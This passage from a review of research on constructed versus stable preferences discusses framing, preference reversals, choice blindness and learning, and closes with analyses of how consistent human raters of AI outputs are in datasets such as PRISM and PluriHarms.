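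The slider valuations were also consistent. People who gave one bet with a large prize a high value nearly always gave a similar bet a high value too, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But the correlation between a person's slider value for the £50 bet and the value inferred from their choices was only 0.17. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed a student who showed the same pattern. He chose the safer bet all three times, but priced the other one higher each time. A retest of only his choices, or only how he ranked the bets by price, would have shown perfect agreement.

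Random error can explain some preference reversals, but not most of them. Anyone who attributes reversals to noise must also assume that pricing or choosing is biased.

### Majorities that change sides

Pure noise also has a limited effect on a majority. In the disease problem, let π be the share of people who truly prefer the sure program and e the error rate under a given wording. If e is the same for everyone, the share choosing the sure program is ½ + (π − ½)(1 − 2e). The error rate can differ between wordings, but as long as it is below one half for both, both shares stay on the same side of one half. The observed shares, 72 and 22 per cent, do not fit this pattern.

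This argument fails if people with different preferences make errors at different rates. Suppose that 44 per cent truly prefer the sure program and 56 per cent truly prefer the gamble. When the outcomes are described as lives saved, everyone in the first group chooses what they prefer and half of the second group err, so 44 + 28 = 72 per cent choose the sure program. When the outcomes are described as deaths, half of the first group err and everyone in the second group chooses what they prefer, so 22 per cent choose the sure program. Tversky and Kahneman reported these same percentages. The difference of 50 points is the largest that this explanation can produce if error rates are no more than one half. The smaller effect in the Many Labs replication is well within that limit. But the errors in this example always favor the sure program when the description is of lives saved and the gamble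 when it is of deaths, so they are a bias, even though no individual is wrong more than half the time.

Economists' most thorough debate about noise concerns the common-ratio effect. In a version published by Kahneman and Tversky in 1979, 80 per cent of people preferred 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. When the experimenters divided both probabilities by four, 65 per cent preferred a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. Under expected utility theory, in which people weight the value of each prize by its probability, dividing both probabilities by the same number cannot change which lottery is better.

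Dividing the probabilities by four can change how often people make mistakes, because it also divides the difference in value by four, while the errors may stay as large as before. On the Bradley–Terry scale, people choose the better lottery 88 per cent of the time when it leads by two points and 62 per cent of the time when it leads by half a point. A researcher who looked only for a shift between the two questions would therefore find a large one even among people who follow the theory but make random errors.

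McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to avoid this problem by asking for valuations. In an online experiment, 900 participants named the certain sum that was as good as a lottery. They also named the prize that would make a lottery with a reduced chance of winning as good as the original lottery with its chance of winning scaled down. Someone who follows expected utility theory should name the same amount both times, apart from error. The answers gave no evidence of the systematic preference that the common-ratio effect suggests. McGranaghan and colleagues also gave the same participants pairs of choices and showed how noise could produce the effect in people without the preference.

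In *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) reply that valuations can mislead too. When a person is risk-averse, random errors in judging a lottery don't average out in the sums she names. They recommend checking whether the majority preference reverses, which is a fair test under many models of error. In 143 earlier studies, it reversed in the expected direction 41 per cent of the time and in the opposite direction 7 per cent of the time. In McGranaghan and colleagues' data, each kind of reversal occurred 10 per cent of the time. Part of the difference comes from the choice of lotteries, since earlier researchers mostly used pairs of nearly equal average value, where a reversal is easiest to find.

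By the same reasoning as in the disease problem, most of the 143 results also fall within the range that a mixed population with unequal error rates could produce. Echenique and Tserenjigmid object that a test this lenient detects almost nothing. They simulated people who departed substantially from expected utility theory, and the lenient test detected the departure in 3 of 10,000 runs, compared with 9,727 for the majority test. This is a good reason not to treat a result within the noise range as evidence for noise, but it doesn't show that such results come from real preferences.

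A different kind of noise can reverse majorities even when it is symmetrical. In *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*, Bhatia and Loomes (2017) simulated people whose attitude to risk varies from one choice to the next and who also make errors in responding. One simulated person chooses between $5 for certain and an even chance of $10 or nothing. Although she is slightly averse to risk on average, she takes the gamble 53 per cent of the time, because her bold moments raise that rate more than her cautious moments lower it. At her boldest, she likes the gamble so much that errors rarely stop her, and she takes it 95 per cent of the time. At her most cautious, she prefers the $5 by only a little, so errors still lead her to take the gamble 34 per cent of the time.

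Bhatia and Loomes also simulated people who on average wanted the lottery with the highest average payout, and these people showed the common-ratio effect, but with very small majorities. With the settings they used, about 52.5 per cent of choices favored the certain payment in the first question and about 50.3 per cent favored the riskier lottery in the second, compared with Kahneman and Tversky's 80 and 65 per cent. The simulation shows that symmetrical noise can reverse a majority, but not that such noise caused the large reversals observed in experiments. Its noise also includes an attitude to risk that changes with every question, which, like Thurstone's momentary values, is already close to construction.

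### Whether two wordings ask the same thing

All of these arguments depend on the questions being equivalent, which McKenzie and colleagues dispute. "200 people will be saved" may mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" may mean at least 400. On that reading, the sure program is better in the first version than in the second, and people who change sides are being sensible. In 2014 the psychologist David Mandel found that most people did read the numbers as minimums, and that the framing effect disappeared when he added "exactly". Other researchers have since found that the effect survives such clarifications, so ambiguity may explain part of it but probably not all.

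Wording can also be a hint. A health official who talks about the lives a program will save may be recommending it, and a listener without better information could reasonably take the advice. As with anchors, though, a hint matters most to people who have not already decided.

The objection is also strong against Hsee's dictionary experiment. Students who saw both dictionaries learned something about how many entries such a book can have, while those who saw only one didn't. Both groups could have had the same values and applied them to different information. Their answers are therefore weak evidence that the students had no preference about dictionaries. They do show that separate judgments can be poorly informed, which matters for anyone who asks raters to score outputs one at a time.

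Preference reversals between bets are much harder to explain this way, because being asked for a price gives a person no new information about the bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic stated every probability and payoff in both tasks, and the people in Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment saw the same bets dozens of times in one session.

### A biased report or nothing to report

A biased answer can still reflect an existing preference, and there is some reason to think that people do have an underlying ranking of the bets. A person's price for a bet is supposed to be the sum she finds exactly as good as the bet. People in Loomes and Pogrebna's main experiment priced the £50 bet at £18.32 on average, but their choices implied that they would have accepted about £6.55 instead. Many would evidently have taken £10 over a bet they had just priced much higher. So their prices were wrong, whatever their preferences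 were, but their choices were fairly consistent with one another. This is what one would expect if people had moderately stable preferences but a poor method of turning them into prices.

Loomes and Pogrebna, like Slovic, do not treat choices as the true preference. The road safety programs give a reason for this caution, because people who choose by the most important feature and neglect the rest can make consistent choices that still ignore something they care about. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, compared three methods of identifying mistaken choices about risk. These were based respectively on people's specific misconceptions, their confidence, and whether they behave the same way in a related task that has a right answer. The methods gave conflicting results about which choices were mistaken and what people's legitimate preferences were.

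When Lichtenstein and Slovic confronted 11 students with their reversals, six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more did so after the experimenter showed how she could exploit the inconsistency to take their points. She could sell them the $ bet at their own price, swap it for the P bet they preferred, and buy that back for less. The other two refused to change anything and said both answers reflected their true feelings. The nine who changed an answer may have been correcting a mistake or deciding for the first time how much a large prize was worth to them compared with a good chance of winning.

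In the disease problem, neither wording is more correct than the other, so there is no equivalent of checking a price against a choice. Kahneman and Tversky reported in 1984 that people who had answered both versions were typically puzzled by the conflict. After rereading the problems, they still preferred the sure program when the wording described lives saved and the gamble when it described deaths, yet they also wanted to be consistent. If they had a firm view about risking lives and the wording had merely misled them, they should have been able to say which answer was the mistake. People who can't, even with both versions in front of them, probably had no settled view about the programs, although they clearly cared about the lives at stake.

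## Studies of what happens to a preference after the first answer

Someone who forms a preference in order to answer a question may keep it afterwards or lose it. If she keeps it, she will answer consistently on a retest, even if her first answer was arbitrary. Otherwise she has to form another preference next time, and it may be different. Researchers have investigated which happens by measuring what people value before, during and after a decision, by deceiving them about what they chose, and by giving them practice.

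### Ratings that rise to support a choice

In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) asked 28 students in Los Angeles to make an imaginary job choice. The students first rated possible job features from −5 to +5, then chose between two offers. Splendor, a store chain, offered an 18-minute commute and a private office, but paid $600 less than the industry average and gave little vacation. Bonnie's Best paid $800 more than the average and gave more vacation, but the job came with a 35-minute commute and a cubicle. The students rated the features again right after choosing and once more a week later.

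Students who chose Splendor came to rate its good features higher and its poor ones less harshly, and they rated the rival offer's features lower. Among those who chose Bonnie's Best, the ratings shifted toward Bonnie's Best instead. A score measuring how far the ratings favored the chosen offer averaged 0.41 before the students saw the offers, 0.95 just after they chose, and 0.10 a week later. The difference between 0.41 and 0.10 was not significant.

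A second experiment, with 82 students, tested how quickly the shift fades. Each student made two job choices and rated the features again ten minutes after the second. For the second choice, the score went from 0.84 to 1.56 and back to 1.01. For the first, it went from 0.24 to 0.97 and was still 0.90 up to 15 minutes later. As Simon and colleagues report, ratings returned to baseline in three of the four groups of choosers, but the fourth group, who chose Bonnie's Best, made up 63 per cent of the students. Evidently, only some shifts fade within minutes.

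Some of the change was still there after a week. Students in the first experiment also rated how much weight each aspect of a job deserved, from 0 to 8. The weight they gave to the aspects on which their chosen job was worse fell from 5.7 to 4.6 when they chose, and had recovered only to 4.75 a week later. The questions also changed during the experiment. Just after the choice, they named the employer, so a student who rated "a cubicle at Bonnie's Best" may have been thinking of the salary that came with it. Simon and colleagues doubt that this explains why all the features moved in the predicted direction. If it did, it would also explain the later fall, because the final questions returned to the original wording.

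### Why a choice changes its own reasons

Simon and colleagues attribute the shifts to constraint satisfaction, a process in which connected judgments adjust to one another until they fit together. In a computer model of this process, each job and each feature is a point in a network, and the links between them work in both directions. Liking short commutes raises support for Splendor, which in turn raises the rating of short commutes. Rival jobs suppress each other. Activity passes back and forth until it stops changing, and by then one job is clearly ahead.

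As a simplified example of the feedback, suppose the features alone give Splendor a lead of 0.4, and on each pass the new lead is 0.4 plus half of the previous lead. The lead grows to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75, and settles at 0.8. Once the decision is over and the feedback stops, the lead falls back to 0.4. With feedback this weak, a student who starts exactly balanced stays balanced. But if each pass adds more than the previous lead, a trivial difference keeps growing until something else limits it, and a student who had almost no preference ends up with a strong one.

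*Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, by Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak, reports two earlier experiments that show this feedback. In the first, 80 students learned that one of the two employers, Splendor and Bonnie's Best, was in a fun part of town and the other in a dull industrial area. When Splendor had the good location, 92 per cent chose it. When Bonnie's Best had it, 72 per cent chose Bonnie's Best. The students' ratings of the other features, such as commutes and offices, then shifted to favour the job they had chosen. In the second experiment, another 80 students rated the features while waiting to hear whether one employer would be bought out. Those leaning towards Bonnie's Best had already shifted their ratings, so the shift was not merely a justification after the choice. However, those leaning towards Splendor had not yet shifted reliably.

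These results support construction, because the values that people reported when they chose were partly a product of choosing. But the ratings later returned to baseline, which implies that some preferences existed before the choice and outlasted it. Most of the students' choices also agreed with their initial ratings, and Simon and colleagues describe the shifts as an inflation of existing preferences, with no sign of reversals. However, the students rated features one at a time, and a student can have steady views about commutes and salaries without a settled idea of how much salary a shorter commute is worth. The choice depended on that tradeoff because the offers were designed to be about equally attractive.

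A rater in the same position could be sincere and fairly confident each time and still contradict herself. On Monday she leans very slightly towards A, and by the time she answers, she clearly prefers it. By Thursday that preference has faded, so she starts again with almost no preference, and a stray thought may make her lean towards B. She should therefore agree with herself more after five minutes than after five days, even if she has forgotten her first answer.

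Simon and colleagues expect shifts to last longer when the features are new to the person, as for first-time parents buying a stroller, or when the person keeps returning to the decision, as a driver who regrets buying a car might. Their results concern decisions that people stop thinking about once they are made, such as grading an exam, and their experiments used imaginary jobs, with nothing at stake. Shen and Liu (2016), in *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences*, cite a 2012 experiment by Tali Sharot and colleagues in which the effects of a choice lasted much longer, for years.

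### Believing that one has chosen

Psychologists have long held that choosing something makes people like it more. In the standard experiment, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people rate some objects, choose between two that they rated similarly, and rate everything again. The gap between the chosen and rejected objects usually widens. *Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) describes an objection by Keith Chen and Jane Risen that undermines this evidence. Suppose someone likes one of two posters a point more than the other, but errors made her first ratings equal. She chooses the poster she prefers, and her second ratings put it a point ahead on average. Her preference has not changed, but her choice revealed a difference that her first ratings missed. Brehm made the problem worse by excluding the 21 per cent of participants who chose the object they had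 rated lower.

Sharot and colleagues avoided the problem in 2010 by using a choice that could not reveal existing preferences. They told people that the names of two holiday destinations would flash on a screen too briefly to read, and asked them to choose one. In fact, only meaningless strings of letters appeared. The experimenters then displayed two destinations that the person had rated equally and marked one as the person's choice. Believing that they had chosen the marked destination was enough to make people rate it higher afterwards, though they did not rate the other one lower.

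Choice blindness is the failure to notice when an option one rejected is presented as the one chosen. In the original study, in 2005, Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed about 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and about 26 per cent on the most generous count, which included suspicions they mentioned only later. Some justified their choice with details found only in the rejected photograph, such as earrings. At a supermarket tasting stand, shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps between jams or teas, and fewer than half even when the two jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit.

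A person who misses a swap may still have had a preference and simply not have been checking, so her later choices are more informative. In a follow-up that Johansson and colleagues describe, people chose between the same pairs of faces a second time. They picked the same face as before in 93 per cent of ordinary pairs, but in only 56 per cent of the pairs where the experimenters had swapped their choice. They also gave higher ratings to the faces they wrongly believed they had chosen, including when they later rated each face by itself.

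A false belief about the first answer affected the second, which would not have happened if the first answer had merely reported a fixed preference. Yet someone who knew only the 93 per cent figure would have concluded that these people had firm tastes in faces.

Another experiment used the same method with gambles instead of faces. Participants chose between options such as a 45 per cent chance of losing £100 and a certain loss of £50. The experimenters then showed them their choices, with some reversed, and asked whether they wanted to confirm them. Few noticed the reversals, and participants were as satisfied with the reversed choices as with their own. When they faced the gambles again, their attitude to risk had moved in the direction of the reversals.

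Just before Sweden's 2010 election, researchers asked people in the street to mark their positions on 12 campaign issues, then secretly altered the answers to favor the opposing coalition. Participants noticed only 20 per cent of the alterations, and 91 per cent accepted a total score that put them on the other side. When asked again how they intended to vote, 10 per cent had changed sides, 22 per cent had gone from a clear intention to being undecided, and another 10 per cent had become less sure. Roughly 43 per cent still had the same clear voting intention as before. The researchers asked about voting at the end of the same encounter, so nobody knows how long the changes lasted.

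### No preference, a weak one, or a forgotten choice

People who accept a swapped choice may have had no preference between the options, or one so weak that a false record of their choice could outweigh it. They may also have had a definite preference but forgotten which option they picked.

The face experiment allows a rough estimate of how much each explanation accounts for. Suppose that a person's second choice depends on both her original liking for a face and her belief about which face she chose, and that a false belief has as much effect as a true one. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the original face leads by about 2.6 points when liking and belief both favour it (the 93 per cent figure) and by about 0.2 points when belief favours the other face (the 56 per cent figure). Liking then contributes about 1.4 points and belief about 1.2. With no belief about her earlier choice, she would pick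 the same face about 80 per cent of the time. That estimate falls to about 76 per cent if people noticed a quarter of the swaps and ignored those.

If people had no preferences and simply followed what they believed they had chosen, they would have returned to the original face in only about 7 per cent of the swapped pairs. So they probably had some preference in many cases, but it was weak enough that one false belief about their choice had as much influence. This calculation treats every pair alike, but the figures also fit a mixture in which the swap completely replaced the preference in about 43 per cent of pairs and had no effect in the rest.

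Forgetting explains well why people miss the swap, but it explains their later choices less easily. Someone who had forgotten her choice but still preferred the original face should pick it when she sees the pair again. She might instead treat the photograph she was handed as evidence of her taste. In that case, the effect should fade as she forgets the photograph, and her original preference should return. A retest some weeks later would help distinguish this from a lasting change in preference.

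People without a preference may also have a good reason to keep to what they think they chose, if they have no other basis for deciding. *Choices without preferences* (2025) offers a rational analysis of decisions by people whose preferences are incomplete, and applies it to coherent arbitrariness and to sticking with the status quo.

Letting people decline to choose can help distinguish having no preference from finding two options equally good. In Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues' *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, some participants could pay a small cost to put off choosing between real goods, while others had to choose. Choices made freely were generally more consistent than forced ones. For participants who could defer, a model with incomplete preferences also explained behavior better than standard rational choice did. Someone who finds two goods equally good has no reason to pay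 for a delay, since either will do. Choice blindness experiments usually force a choice, so they may overturn some preferences that people would never have volunteered.

Johansson and colleagues think it is a mistake to ask whether only the 20 per cent of opinions that people defended in the Swedish study were real. They think the results threaten the idea of a preference as a lasting state that determines choices. That goes further than their evidence. Voters who kept their voting intention after accepting a false summary of their opinions seem to have had something lasting, even if it was loyalty to a party rather than a set of views on taxes.

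### Whether practice reveals preferences or builds them

Charles Plott, one of the two economists who had tried to discredit preference reversals, proposed the discovered preference hypothesis in 1996. According to Plott, people have consistent preferences but may have to discover them. In an unfamiliar task they act on impulse and their choices look erratic, but with practice, feedback and a reason to take care, they come to choose what they really want. Early inconsistency would then reflect inexperience rather than the lack of a preference.

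Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, take a view between Plott's and pure construction. They suggest that people construct preferences when a kind of product is new to them and develop stable ones with experience. To find out which kind of experience matters, they gave 84 students 20 trials with unpleasant noises that varied in loudness, length and the number of points they earned towards the students' pay. One group only read descriptions of the noises, and a second also heard them. A third chose from pairs in which one noise was plainly better, and a fourth chose from pairs that required a trade-off. Everyone then made 45 choices among ten new noises, listened to each noise they chose, and finally rated all ten.

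The experimenters counted how often a choice contradicted the final ratings. In the group that had only heard the first set of noises, contradictions fell from 35 per cent of the first nine choices to 21 per cent of the last nine. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that hard trade-offs stabilize preferences fastest, but the total number of contradictions did not differ significantly between students who had practised on hard choices and those who had practised on easy ones. The students who had practised on easy choices felt surer of their preferences than those who had practised on hard ones.

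In another of their studies, 39 students made 12 choices, each among three microwave ovens drawn from a set of six, and then rated all six. Sixty per cent of the first six choices contradicted the ratings, compared with 49 per cent of the last six. Random choices would have contradicted the ratings about two thirds of the time, so the early choices were barely better than chance and the later ones still agreed poorly with the ratings. The fall does not prove that preferences were settling, because the later choices came closer in time to the ratings and would have agreed better with them even if the students' tastes had merely been drifting.

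In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) also found that people became more consistent with practice. They showed 308 people in Britain and Germany the same 15 sets of lotteries five times. By the last round, 57.5 per cent made choices that fitted a single consistent ranking, nearly twice as many as in the first. People could not have learned from the lotteries' results, because they never saw them. They may have been working out what they already wanted, or settling on a rule that they could apply every time. About a quarter were consistent across all 75 decisions once the analysis allowed for ties, and about half of these treated at least two lotteries as equally good. Some apparent reversals may therefore have been choices between options that people valued equally.

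Discovery and construction both predict greater consistency, so finding it does not show which is right. Bateman, Burgess and colleagues (2008), in *Contrasting NOAA guidelines with learning design contingent valuation (LDCV)*, tested more specific predictions. In the type of survey they used, a person says whether she would pay a stated price for something, then answers again for a second price, typically higher if she said yes and lower if she said no. If she already had a well-formed value, her first answer would reflect it, and the opening price would not influence her second answer. If coherent arbitrariness were right, the opening price would influence her first valuation and continue to influence later ones. If people learn their preferences, the opening price should matter at first and then lose its influence as they value more things.

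The results favored learning, since repetition moved answers towards what standard economic theory predicts, and the bias and anchoring familiar in this type of question disappeared. This is evidence against the idea that first answers reveal finished values. It is also evidence against the idea that anchors last, though in the noise experiments the first anchor still had an effect after nine rounds. But people may partly have been learning how the survey worked. A respondent who realizes that the prices are arbitrary will stop treating them as hints, whether or not she has discovered what the good is worth to her. *Testing preference formation in learning design contingent valuation (LDCV) using advanced information* (Aravena, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2018) added the possibility that values remain both arbitrary and inconsistent, and applied the approach to what people in Chile would pay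 for renewable energy.

### Learning a way of choosing

Practice can also make a person consistent without her learning what she wants. Suppose a shop sells two toothpastes, one that whitens teeth better and one that freshens breath better. Adding a decoy, a third toothpaste that is slightly worse than the whitening one in one respect and no better in any other, tends to make more people choose the whitening one. A person who sees many such sets of options can learn to look for the one that clearly beats another, and she will then choose quickly and consistently without ever deciding how much whitening she would give up for fresher breath.

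In a 2008 study by On Amir and Jonathan Levav, as Shen and Liu describe it, participants who chose repeatedly with a decoy present learned to use it as a cue and remained more uncertain about how much each feature mattered to them. Their consistency depended on the decoy and did not carry over to sets of options arranged differently.

Shen and Liu found something different when they had 100 students choose in six product categories, about half of them with a decoy present. After a break, the students chose again from the two original options and a compromise between them, which people tend to pick when they are unsure of their priorities. Those who had seen decoys chose the compromise 31 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent of those who had not, and 49 per cent in a small group with no practice. Shen and Liu conclude that the decoys helped students learn what mattered to them.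 But their counts show that the decoys hardly affected the first choices. Students picked the option that the decoy was meant to help 51 per cent of the time with the decoy and 49 per cent without it. So the experiment can't show that a preference created by a decoy carries over to a new setting, though it suggests that some practice does.

### The dispute over inherent preferences

In *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?* (2008), Simonson accepts that context and wording often influence choices, but argues that much of the evidence for construction has a narrower explanation. People find it hard to judge features and trade-offs in absolute terms, so they rely on whatever comparisons are available. A shopper may choose the medium pillow because it is between the soft and the firm one. After a few nights, she will know whether it suits her, regardless of what else was on the shelf. Simonson calls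 a disposition to like or dislike a product an inherent preference. A person can have one before encountering the product, and it becomes apparent when she uses it. Simonson also argues that constructed preferences often don't affect later decisions.

Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift, in *The Synthesis of Preference*, largely agree. They have no doubt that people often construct preferences, but think laboratory experiments may exaggerate how often, partly because most do not measure whether an effect lasts. They recommend running field experiments and using companies' existing customer records.

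In *Preference construction and preference stability*, Bettman, Luce and Payne (2008) reply that constructed preferences can be stable, since a person who constructs a preference from the same materials can reach the same result each time. They also argue that context can affect both what a person expects to enjoy and how much she enjoys it, so experience is not a neutral test. They find the notion of an inherent preference unclear. If any preference that lasts counts as inherent and any that fades counts as constructed, no result could count against Simonson's view.

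An experiment could sharpen the disagreement. Researchers would first record how well each person sleeps on several unlabelled pillows. They would then randomly assign people to a first choice designed to favor either a soft pillow or a firm one, give everyone several weeks with both, and have them choose again from a different selection. If preferences are inherent in Simonson's sense, the early sleep records should predict the last choice, and the first choice no longer should. Equal averages in the two groups would not be enough to show this, because they would also appear if everyone picked at random. If first choices help to build preferences, people who started with soft pillows should still favor them, even after equal experience of both.

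The sleep records from those weeks could also show whether people who were led to choose a firm pillow came to sleep better on firm ones. If they did, the arrangement of the shelf would have created a preference that experience then confirmed, and researchers could no longer use experience to tell an inherent preference from a constructed one.

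## Studies of people who rate AI outputs

Raters normally judge each AI output only once, so we can't tell from most collections of ratings whether a rater would give the same answer again. Ghafouri and colleagues searched for accidental repeats in two collections, PRISM and PluriHarms, and sorted what they found into four kinds of response: non-attitudes, constructed preferences, measurement artifacts and genuine preferences. Measurement artifacts come from a problem with the task or a misreading of it. A genuine preference should last over time, stay the same when the question is reworded, fit the person's related attitudes and predict their behavior.

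### One greeting, three scores

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues had 1,500 people write prompts and score the replies of various AI models. Participants used a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without displaying it. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in this data where one person had given scores at least 15 points apart to the same reply, from the same model, to the same prompt. The gaps averaged 35 points. One person wrote "Hello" and scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100.

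They classed 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, including the greeting, because they couldn't think of a preference that would produce such scores. They classed another 14 as constructed preferences. In one of these, a person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem balanced or evasive depending on what came to mind. Four were artifacts, such as scores of 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt, and one was a genuine preference that had not yet settled.

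Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that the 44 cases don't show how common large gaps are, because the search kept only large ones. The classes also can't independently confirm the theory behind them, because the researchers assigned them partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about that kind of content. They classed all 18 exchanges of greetings, thanks and the like as non-attitudes, along with seven of the eight factual ones, but none of the cases involving opinions, values or creative tasks. The scores barely distinguished the two main classes, with an average gap of 36.5 points for non-attitudes and 33.1 for constructed preferences.

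Many of the 44 may not be retests. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), each rater first scored replies from up to four different models, then continued with the model she had scored highest and rated two of its replies at every turn. A model can produce the same reply twice. Several of the 44 prompts are remarks from the middle of a conversation. In one, the rater thanked the model for some advice, and its reply mentioned her investments. She is unlikely to have made the same remark in two conversations and received the same reply word for word. She probably saw two copies of the reply at one turn and scored one 100 and the other 50.

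If so, we can't tell from the gap whether her opinion lasted. She may have marked one copy as her pick and ignored the other. In four of the nine cases that Ghafouri and colleagues describe in detail, one of the scores is exactly 50, which could come from a slider left near the middle. The greeting has three scores, so it must come from at least two turns.

Even in a true retest, a person might think the greeting was adequate each time without knowing whether an adequate greeting deserves 50 or 100. In the anchoring experiments, irrelevant numbers changed how much people asked to be paid to listen to a noise, but not how they ranked it among other annoyances. The score of 10 is harder to explain as uncertainty about the scale.

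Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM rater gave scores at least 15 points apart on 56 per cent of her pairs of similar prompts. This is a poor measure of inconsistency, because they matched the pairs by prompt and the replies often differed. A rater who gives a good reply 80 and a bad reply to the same question 40 is rating as asked. Ghafouri and colleagues flagged 135 pairs with identical prompts, and only 65 of those also had identical replies.

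### Reworded requests

In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI were on a scale from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same request twice, but Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar requests and judged three to be equivalent. For these three pairs, a rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other in 71 per cent of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17 per cent.

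| Subject of the two requests | Average harm, first wording | Average harm, second wording | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

The first reactor request asked for steps to override the boron controls and raise reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms. The second asked for a plan to maximize power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. One person scored the first 100 and the second 0. Ghafouri and colleagues regard the two as the same request in different technical language, and take such gaps as evidence of constructed preferences. But raters who know little about reactors could reasonably infer different intentions, since ignoring alarms sounds like sabotage while maximizing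 output sounds like something an operator might want. The average score fell by 15 points, which random error would not produce. The drop could be a framing effect or a response to a real difference in meaning.

For the requests about the app, by contrast, the averages almost match, yet more than a fifth of the raters gave scores over 30 points apart, so some raters' scores must have gone up and others' down. Random error could explain this, and so could different considerations coming to mind. The two banking requests are separate questions, one about executives' degrees and the other about where the chief executive studied. They are equivalent only in being harmless. Nearly everyone scored both close to zero, which left little room for a gap between the scores.

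In the other four pairs, the researchers expected the worse request to score higher. In 8 per cent of cases, a rater scored the supposedly milder request more than 15 points above the worse one. One person gave 100 to a request for a description of children tormenting a stray cat and 6 to a request for a more graphic version. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret these reversals as non-attitudes, but a slip of the slider could produce the same scores, and a single researcher decided which requests were worse. They also surveyed 15 people about two reworded pairs and found a significant shift in one, but the sample was too small to support a firm conclusion.

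### Harm verdicts that change when raters are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of requests. For this result, they measured inconsistency without repeating any questions. They sorted the requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme, and divided this by the variance expected for the same number of requests drawn at random from everything she had scored. A ratio near 1 means that her scores on privacy, for example, varied as much as her scores in general. A rater who carefully separates innocent questions about privacy from dangerous ones can therefore look inconsistent.

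The maximum score of 100 also distorts the ratio. Suppose a lenient rater scores five dangerous requests at 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and five mild ones at 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. A strict rater thinks every request is 30 points worse, but she can't go above 100, so she scores the dangerous ones 80, 90, 100, 100 and 100. Her ratio for the dangerous theme is about 0.12 and the lenient rater's is about 0.27, although they are equally sure of their views. On the mild theme the strict rater has the higher ratio, so the overall effect depends on the mix of requests. In PluriHarms, raters with below-median ratios gave scores 13 points higher on average than the rest. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters tend to be more permissive, but the maximum score could account for part of the difference.

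To count changed verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and called a request harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. Compared with draws from all the raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 requests, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Since verdicts changed with either half, some of the changes probably come just from using a different set of people. A comparison with halves chosen at random would show how many.

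In the same analysis, most raters' scores varied less within a theme than across randomly chosen requests. This result points towards stability, since it shows that they were not simply answering at random.

### Noise and inattention

A critic could say that a richer noise model, with separate error rates for each rater and item, would account for these inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist, but reply that the four kinds of response need different treatment and that errors that favour permissive verdicts are not ordinary noise. Their first point is reasonable, since a developer should discard a random answer but might keep one that depends on context. But it doesn't help anyone tell which kind a given answer is, and the second point relies on the ratio that the ceiling distorts.

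They argue that inattention alone can't explain the inconsistencies, because these persist among people who pass attention checks and answer clear items consistently, and because they vary with wording and content. But an attention check mainly catches people who are careless throughout. It won't catch someone who skims one reply in forty, as the person who gave 47 to an echo of the prompt may have done. Difficult wording may also make skimming more likely.

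Researchers who run such studies often suspect that participants were not paying attention. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment in which people compared pairs of videos, and analyzes only the answers they gave with high confidence. The stated reason was that low confidence on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants, often reflects disengagement or rushing rather than real uncertainty. This is a judgment from experience, and the filter would also discard answers from attentive people who had no preference.

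### Swapped choices

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the choice blindness experiments to AI outputs. Fifty people from Prolific each made 20 comparisons between replies from an AI assistant and wrote explanations for ten of their choices. For four of the ten, the page showed the reply they had rejected, labelled as the one they had chosen. People noticed 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91 per cent went undetected, and 39 of the 50 people noticed none.

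Wu counted a swap as detected only if people explicitly said in their explanation that the wrong reply was on the page. Some people may have noticed without objecting. Nine people who had not objected to any of the four swaps later described the manipulation in a questionnaire, although a question about it may have given them the idea.

The explanations are more informative than the detection rate. AI models, with manual checks, sorted them by which reply they described. Sixty-nine fitted the reply the person had originally chosen, 42 fitted the swapped one, and 71 were too vague to fit either. People who praised details of their original choice with the other reply in front of them had remembered something about their choice but failed to check the page against that memory. The 42 explanations that fitted the swapped reply show how little a written explanation proves. For example, one person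 had chosen an account of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the rejected reply, which said that Lucifer is a planet.

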